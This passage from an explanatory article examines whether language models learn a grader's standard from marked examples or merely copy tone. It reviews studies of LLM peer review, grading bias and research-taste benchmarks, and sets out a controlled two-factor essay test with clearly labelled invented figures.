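|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 144 | 93 | 51 |
| Too low | 68 | 31 | 37 |
| Too high | 82 | 38 | 44 |
| Total | 294 | 162 | 132 |

The model corrected 69 scores but changed 51 right scores to wrong ones, even though the right score was in the prompt. Its scores evidently vary a lot whenever the prompt changes, so some of the 69 corrections, and some of the changes in the accompanying reviews, were probably due to chance.

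Preiss and Yang used a classifier to label the sentences in the reviews as praise, criticism or other kinds of statement. The framing of the reviews changed with the score. When the model corrected a score that had been too low, the balance of praise over criticism typically rose by 0.125, compared with 0.022 when the score stayed too low. When it corrected a score that had been too high, the share of sentences presenting the work as novel or world-leading typically fell by 0.064, whereas it rose by 0.043 when the score stayed too high.

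The reasons changed much less. Another model compared the reviews with the specialists' reports, giving half credit for points that a review partly covered.

| Points in the specialists' reports | Coverage where the model corrected its score | Coverage where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths, in papers first scored too low | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Weaknesses, in papers first scored too high | 0.24 | 0.20 |
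| Weaknesses in practical impact, in papers first scored too high | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Weaknesses in method, in papers first scored too high | 0.10 | 0.16 |

When the model lowered its score to the right level, its verdict and tone became more like the specialists', but its review still covered only about a quarter of the weaknesses that had led them to that score. It covered weaknesses in impact and method slightly less often than when its score stayed too high.

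The gap in coverage between strengths and weaknesses arises partly because the comparison takes strengths from papers the model had scored too low and weaknesses from papers it had scored too high. A model is likely to score a paper too high when it has missed the weaknesses. That helps explain why coverage of weaknesses is so much lower here than the 0.79 that Żurawicki and colleagues found across all papers, though the models, the field and the method of judging coverage also differed. None of this explains why coverage barely improved when the score did, though.

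Harsh examples could affect a review in the same way. If the teacher's low marks lead a model to predict a 2, it may write a comment typical of that mark, using whatever criticisms are easiest to generate. Similarly, when Mixtral was given graded answers, it wrote keyword rules that looked like a marking standard but lacked the reasoning behind the grades.

### Style examples and existing skills

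A few examples can still greatly improve a model's answers even if they convey only style, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They studied base models, which have been pre-trained but not further trained to answer requests. Such a model may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing a list. Lin and colleagues put a general instruction and three examples before each request. The example answers were polite, well organised and detailed, like those of an AI assistant. GPT-4 rated strong base models given this prompt about as highly as versions fine-tuned to be assistants.

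Every request used the same three examples, so the knowledge for hundreds of different answers must have come from pre-training. Lin and colleagues also compared base models with their fine-tuned versions one token at a time. At most positions, both ranked the same next token first. The differences were mainly in stylistic tokens, such as those that introduce a new point or a safety warning.

This is task recognition on a large scale, and the same could happen with reviewing. A model that can already spot a missing control group might mention it only after seeing reviews that discuss such details. Its reviews would then improve even though the examples taught it nothing about control groups. This is one possible explanation for why reviews in *PeerCheck* were more specific when the prompt included human reviews.

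Style can also make a model seem more capable than it is. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers, a much stronger intervention than putting examples in a prompt. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to at least 98%, but broad imitation did not improve accuracy on a test of factual questions. Crowd workers without expert knowledge often preferred answers that sounded confident and correct but were wrong. Helpfulness ratings have a similar weakness as evidence about reviews. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2023 pilot study in which ten participants rated GPT-4's reviews, on average, as helpful as human ones. The finding that criticism barely increased when the papers got worse concerns a later model, GPT-4o.

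## How to test whether the standard was learned

To find out what a model learns from marked essays, a teacher can use the test below, which independently varies which quality earns the marks and whether the comments are warm or harsh. A model that has learned the standard will rank new essays differently when the standard changes, while one that has only imitated the style will change the tone of its comments to match the examples but keep the same ranking.

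### Two standards and two tones

The test starts with eight essays on one question. Four have good evidence and four have poor evidence, and in each group two are fluent and two are clumsy. One marker scores only the evidence, giving a 5 for good and a 2 for poor, while another scores only the prose, giving a 5 for fluent and a 2 for clumsy.

| Essays (two of each) | Evidence marker | Fluency marker |
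|---|---|---|
| Good evidence, fluent | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Good evidence, clumsy | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Poor evidence, fluent | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Poor evidence, clumsy | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Both markers give four 5s and four 2s, so the spread of scores doesn't reveal which standard was used. Some essays are good or bad in both evidence and fluency. Without them, the evidence marker's scores would also fit the rule "fluent essays get a 2".

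Each set of scores then has two versions, one with warm comments and one with harsh comments. Warm comments are kind even next to a 2 ("Thank you for this. Keep going."), and harsh ones are curt even next to a 5 ("Fine. Next."). None of the comments mentions evidence or fluency, because a comment such as "No evidence" states part of the standard, and a model could follow it as an instruction without learning anything from the scores. A second run with reasons in the comments would show how much the reasons add.

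The test uses 200 new pairs of essays. In each pair, one essay has good evidence and clumsy prose, and the other has poor evidence and fluent prose, so the two markers would rank every pair in opposite orders. The model gives each essay a score and a comment in a separate call. The essay with the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Only the order within a pair counts, so marking every essay a point lower would not change the winners.

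The table shows how often the evidence-rich essay might win under each of the four prompts. All the figures are invented.

| Examples in the prompt | Imitation | Recognition | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence marker, warm | 54% | 31% | 82% |
| Evidence marker, harsh | 52% | 30% | 80% |
| Fluency marker, warm | 50% | 29% | 24% |
| Fluency marker, harsh | 48% | 28% | 22% |
| Effect of the standard | 4 points | 2 points | 58 points |

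In the imitation column, the evidence-rich essay wins 53% of the time on average with the evidence marker's examples and 49% with the fluency marker's, a difference of 4 points. Each average covers 400 pairs, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.53 × 0.47 / 400 + 0.49 × 0.51 / 400) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 11 points. Suppose that a program also rates the sentiment of the model's comments from −1 to +1, and that the average goes from −0.3 with harsh examples to +0.6 with warm ones. The model has then picked up the tone and no detectable part of the standard, which is imitation. With four times as many pairs, a 4-point effect might turn out to be real, but it would still be tiny next to the 58 points of a model that had learned the standard.

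In the recognition column, the model marks by its own preference, here for polished prose, whichever examples it gets. A model that by default weighted evidence and fluency equally would end up near 50%, like the imitator. Adding some pairs in which one essay is better in both respects would distinguish that model from the imitator. A model that recognises the task should nearly always prefer the better essay, while one that gives typical scores regardless of quality should prefer it about half the time.

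It also helps to record the model's average score. Both markers average 3.5, so if the model's average falls when the example comments are harsh, their tone has affected the model's scores as well as its comments.

The standard error above accounts for chance in the choice of test pairs, but not in the choice of examples. For example, the four essays with good evidence may all quote a statistic, and the model may have learned to reward statistics. Using 20 different sets of eight essays, each with ten of the test pairs, would reduce this risk. The teacher could then judge the uncertainty from how much the results vary between sets.

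### Controls

Whether the effect of the standard is large or small, it can have several explanations. Each of these controls rules out one.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| No examples | The model already preferred the right essays |
| The standard stated in words | The model cannot apply this standard at all |
| Shuffled scores | The essays or the scores had an effect without their pairing |
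| Examples from another subject or in another style | The model copied scores from essays that looked similar |
| An unfamiliar standard | The examples only selected a type of marker the model already knew |

The zero-shot prompt matters most when all the examples come from one marker. If the evidence-rich essay wins 80% of the time with no examples, then a rise to 82% with the evidence marker's examples is almost no evidence that the model learned that marker's standard. The fluency marker's examples are a better test of such a model, because following them would require reversing its existing preference.

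Stating the standard in words gives a practical upper limit on the effect to expect from examples. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evidence-rich essay wins 88% of the time when the prompt says to mark only on evidence, and 15% when it says to mark only on fluency. The difference is 73 points. The learner's 58 points are about four fifths of that, and the imitator's 4 points are about a twentieth. If the stated standard changed the win rate by only 6 points, a small effect of examples would be weak evidence about learning, since the model couldn't apply the standard even when the prompt stated it.

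Models can fail to apply even quite simple standards. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 answers to questions in maths, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammar mistakes, in informal language and in the phrasing of a non-native speaker, trying to keep the content the same. They told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B not to penalise grammar, spelling or style. On essays, both models still scored every kind of rewrite lower, by 0.3 to 1.9 points out of 10 on average, and informal language lowered scores the most. Scores in maths and programming hardly changed. If a plain instruction to ignore style doesn't work, a model may well fail to learn the same rule from eight marked essays.

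A random shuffle of eight scores can leave part of the old pattern in place. Giving one essay of each kind a 5 and the other a 2 is safer, because then neither evidence nor fluency predicts the score. The learner's results should then return to the zero-shot level. Reversing the scores, as in the experiments on labels, is a useful extra check, but a model can follow reversed scores just by inverting the scale.

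For the control with another subject, the examples might be history essays and the test pairs biology essays. A model that has learned to reward evidence should still reward it. Some drop in accuracy is reasonable, though, because good evidence is often a document in history and a measurement in biology. Rewriting the examples as letters to a newspaper avoids this problem, because it changes only the style and keeps the subject the same.

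The last control matters because marking on evidence and marking on fluency are both familiar, so the model might only be choosing between two types of marker it already knows. That would be enough for many teachers. Testing whether the model can learn a new standard requires a rule that nobody marks by but that is easy to check. For example, an essay could get a 5 if the writer raises an objection to their own claim before giving any evidence, and a 2 otherwise. Without examples, a model should have no preference between essays that differ only in this way. If it can apply the rule when told it, and also follows the rule after seeing scored examples, it has learned the rule from the prompt.

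### Asking for the rule

Another approach is to ask the model what the marker's rule is. *Beyond Prediction*, from October 2026, tested how well language models can answer such a question, using 48 artificial rules. Each item had seven or eight features, and each feature was low, medium or high. A hidden rule used at most four features to decide whether an action would "help" or "hurt" the item. For example, the action might help only if the first feature was low or medium and the fourth was medium or high. Other rules required only one condition to be true, or a minimum number of them.

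Each prompt contained 100 or 200 labelled items. The researchers listed every possible rule of the relevant form to check that only one fitted the examples. Prompts with 100 examples singled out 47 of the 48 rules, and prompts with 200 singled out all 48. So if a model gave the wrong rule, ambiguous examples were almost never the reason.

In the same check, the typical number of rival rules that still fitted after five examples ranged from 82 to more than 41,000, depending on the type of rule. After 30 examples, it was between zero and four. Even more rules would fit the harsh teacher's five essays, because essays have far more than eight features.

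Four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights used the same examples for two tasks, labelling new items and stating the rule. They labelled 67% to 83% of the new items correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers applied the models' stated rules to the new items, only 50% to 63% of the labels were right. The models never listed exactly the right features. On average they named about seven, which is nearly all of them.

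In a comparison on identical items, the rules that the models stated gave the wrong label for about a third or slightly more of the items that the models had labelled correctly. Trouble with applying rules doesn't explain this, because when the researchers supplied the true rule, the models labelled 64% to 100% of the items correctly, depending on the model, the type of rule and its wording. Asking the models to reason first or to revise their stated rule did not reliably improve the rule. Newer models may do better.

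A model can also learn to state a rule without being able to apply it. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, to state rules. It then stated 96% of new rules correctly, but its accuracy at labelling items fell from 64% to 50%, no better than guessing. Training on both tasks together raised both figures to at least 97%. Stating a rule and using it are therefore separate skills, and success at one is weak evidence of the other. Mixtral's results are consistent with this. After it saw graded answers, its marking rules got much worse but its grading barely changed.

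A model asked for the marking rule might say "evidence counts for more than style" about almost any teacher, so the teacher should ask for the rule under all four prompts. If the answer comes from the examples, it should differ between the evidence marker and the fluency marker but stay the same when only the tone changes.

### Editing the feature that the rule names

A stated rule is more useful when the teacher checks it against the model's scores. Suppose the rule is that this marker rewards evidence and ignores fluency. The teacher can take 50 new essays and replace the evidence in each with unsupported claims of the same length. In a separate set of copies, the teacher can make the prose clumsy and keep the evidence. If the model follows the rule, only the loss of evidence should lower the scores.

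The edits need testing with both markers' examples. Removing the evidence might lower an essay's score by 1.2 points with the evidence marker's examples and by 1.1 points with the fluency marker's. In that case, the model does reward evidence, so its stated rule is true, but it would have done so without the evidence marker's examples. If the same edit lowered the score by 2 points with the evidence marker's examples and by almost nothing with the fluency marker's, the examples would explain the difference.

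This method depends on changing one feature at a time, which is hard to do. When Jadhav and colleagues rewrote essays in informal language, some arguments may have become less precise, in which case a lower score would be partly fair. Asking a few teachers to mark both versions for content, without telling them what changed, would show whether the edit had affected more than the style.

### Comparing reasons with a human marker's

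If the teacher's reasons are available, a test can measure how closely the model's reasons resemble them. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, did this for emails written by 30 American college students of Mandarin Chinese. Seven models received graded examples, then scored the emails from 0 to 6 and explained each score. The researchers used cosine similarity to compare these explanations with those of one certified human rater.

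The models' reasons were generally slightly more similar to the rater's when the scores differed by a point than when they matched, though one would expect the reverse. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average similarity was 0.57 when the scores matched and 0.62 when they were one point apart. GPT-4o's scores agreed best with the rater's, with a QWK of 0.86, but its reasons were not among the three most similar sets when the scores matched. OpenAI's o1 ranked first on similarity, with a QWK of only 0.66. With 30 emails, differences this small could be due to chance, but the results don't support treating similar text as evidence of shared reasons.

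Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, examined the measures themselves. They showed experienced teachers three comments on the same piece of student work and asked which one differed most in content. For essay feedback, this meant the change that the comment asked the student to make. The teachers made 640 such choices about comments on maths lessons and 458 about essay feedback. The researchers then converted each measure's similarity scores into a prediction of what the teachers would choose:

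P(A is the odd one out) = 1 − (sim(A, B) + sim(A, C)) / (sim(A, B) + sim(A, C) + sim(B, C)).

Suppose A is the harsh teacher's "Weak. No evidence for the main claim.", B is "Weak. No clear structure." and C is a friendly request for a source behind the main claim. A similarity measure based on wording might give A and B a score of 0.6, A and C 0.3, and B and C 0.1. C's two scores add up to 0.4 out of a total of 1, so the probability that C is the odd one out is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, making C the most likely choice. A teacher would pick B because it is the only comment that asks for a different change.

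The table shows how far several methods were from the teachers' choices. A distance of 0 would be perfect agreement.

| Method | Comments on maths lessons | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing evenly | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Shared words (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Cosine similarity (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4.1, asked to pick the odd one out | 0.541 | 0.374 |

On the maths comments, shared words and cosine similarity did no better than guessing. When Nam and colleagues rewrote two comments in a more formal style without changing their content, the comments' scores on five cosine similarity measures rose by 17% to 82%. Ratings by two language models changed by 5% or less. This test covered only two comments, but it supports the suspicion that high similarity scores for machine-written reviews partly reflect their style.

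Asking GPT-4.1 directly worked better, though not well enough to replace teachers. On maths comments, it matched the teachers' majority choice 71% of the time when they found the choice easy and 44% of the time when they found it hard. Guessing would match 33% of the time.

The same method works for the two-factor test. For each new essay, the judges would see comments from the evidence marker, the fluency marker and the model, all with reasons, and pick the one whose criticism differs from the other two. If the model learned one marker's standard from the examples in the prompt, the judges should usually pick the other marker's comment.

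### Headroom

Examples can improve a model's marking only if the model doesn't already mark as the teacher does and the teacher's standard is consistent enough for someone else to follow. Headroom is the gap between how well the model agrees with the teacher without examples and how well another qualified person can. Without headroom, you can't tell from a null result what the examples conveyed.

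*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark where this gap is large. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 machine-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. A model has to identify which proposal that researcher preferred.

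Other researchers' scores matched 77% of these preferences. Of the 19 models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best at 60% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst at 41%. Guessing would match 50%, and each model's result has a margin of error of about ten points. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

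The 77% depended on careful selection. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Labels based on those first impressions would have given a model almost no common standard to learn. Before testing a model, a teacher should ask a colleague to mark some of the same pairs by the same standard.

Baig and colleagues also ran several of the controls described above. They compared prompts that included the researchers' rubric, examples, both, or neither. The examples were scores, rankings and comments on three proposals for each of 30 other research questions.

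| Model | No help | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

Four of these five models did better with examples alone than with no help. But a rubric is much shorter, and adding examples to it helped only two of the five. Across all 19 models, it raised accuracy for 12 and lowered it for six, with an average gain of about three points. Such a small gain could easily be chance, since every model judged the same 92 pairs.

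Baig and colleagues took the models' written reasons as a sign that the examples had led to crude rules of thumb. In one explanation, the model first called a researcher "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3", then listed the kinds of project that person tended to mark down. This criticism is a little harsh, because the prompt had asked the model to predict that researcher's scores. A model can use what someone dislikes to work out which of two proposals they preferred, though not the fact that they give a lot of 3s. A written reason, like a stated rule, also may not be what determined the answer.

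The researchers also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgements of importance correlated closely with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the human ones (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgements of novelty were nearly unrelated to their own preferences (−0.22 to 0.12) but predicted the human ones moderately well (0.36 to 0.51). The models could therefore already judge novelty to some extent, but the examples would have needed to convey how much weight these researchers gave it.

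A low score on *TASTE* doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong post about it objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had also had too few resources for a considered opinion. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a different test of research judgement, had models design a series of experiments on a fixed problem and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best human expert. *TASTE* measures agreement with ten particular people rather than results. Agreement is the right measure for someone who wants a model to follow one teacher's standard, even if the model's own standard is just as good.

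In TASTE, reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points on average, which is a good reason to mark essays one at a time. Four proposals appeared in ten pairs each, and without those pairs Haiku 4.5's score fell from 56% to 40%, so each test essay should appear in only one pair. A test with separate pairs for each condition needs about 400 pairs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement, more than four times as many as TASTE contains.
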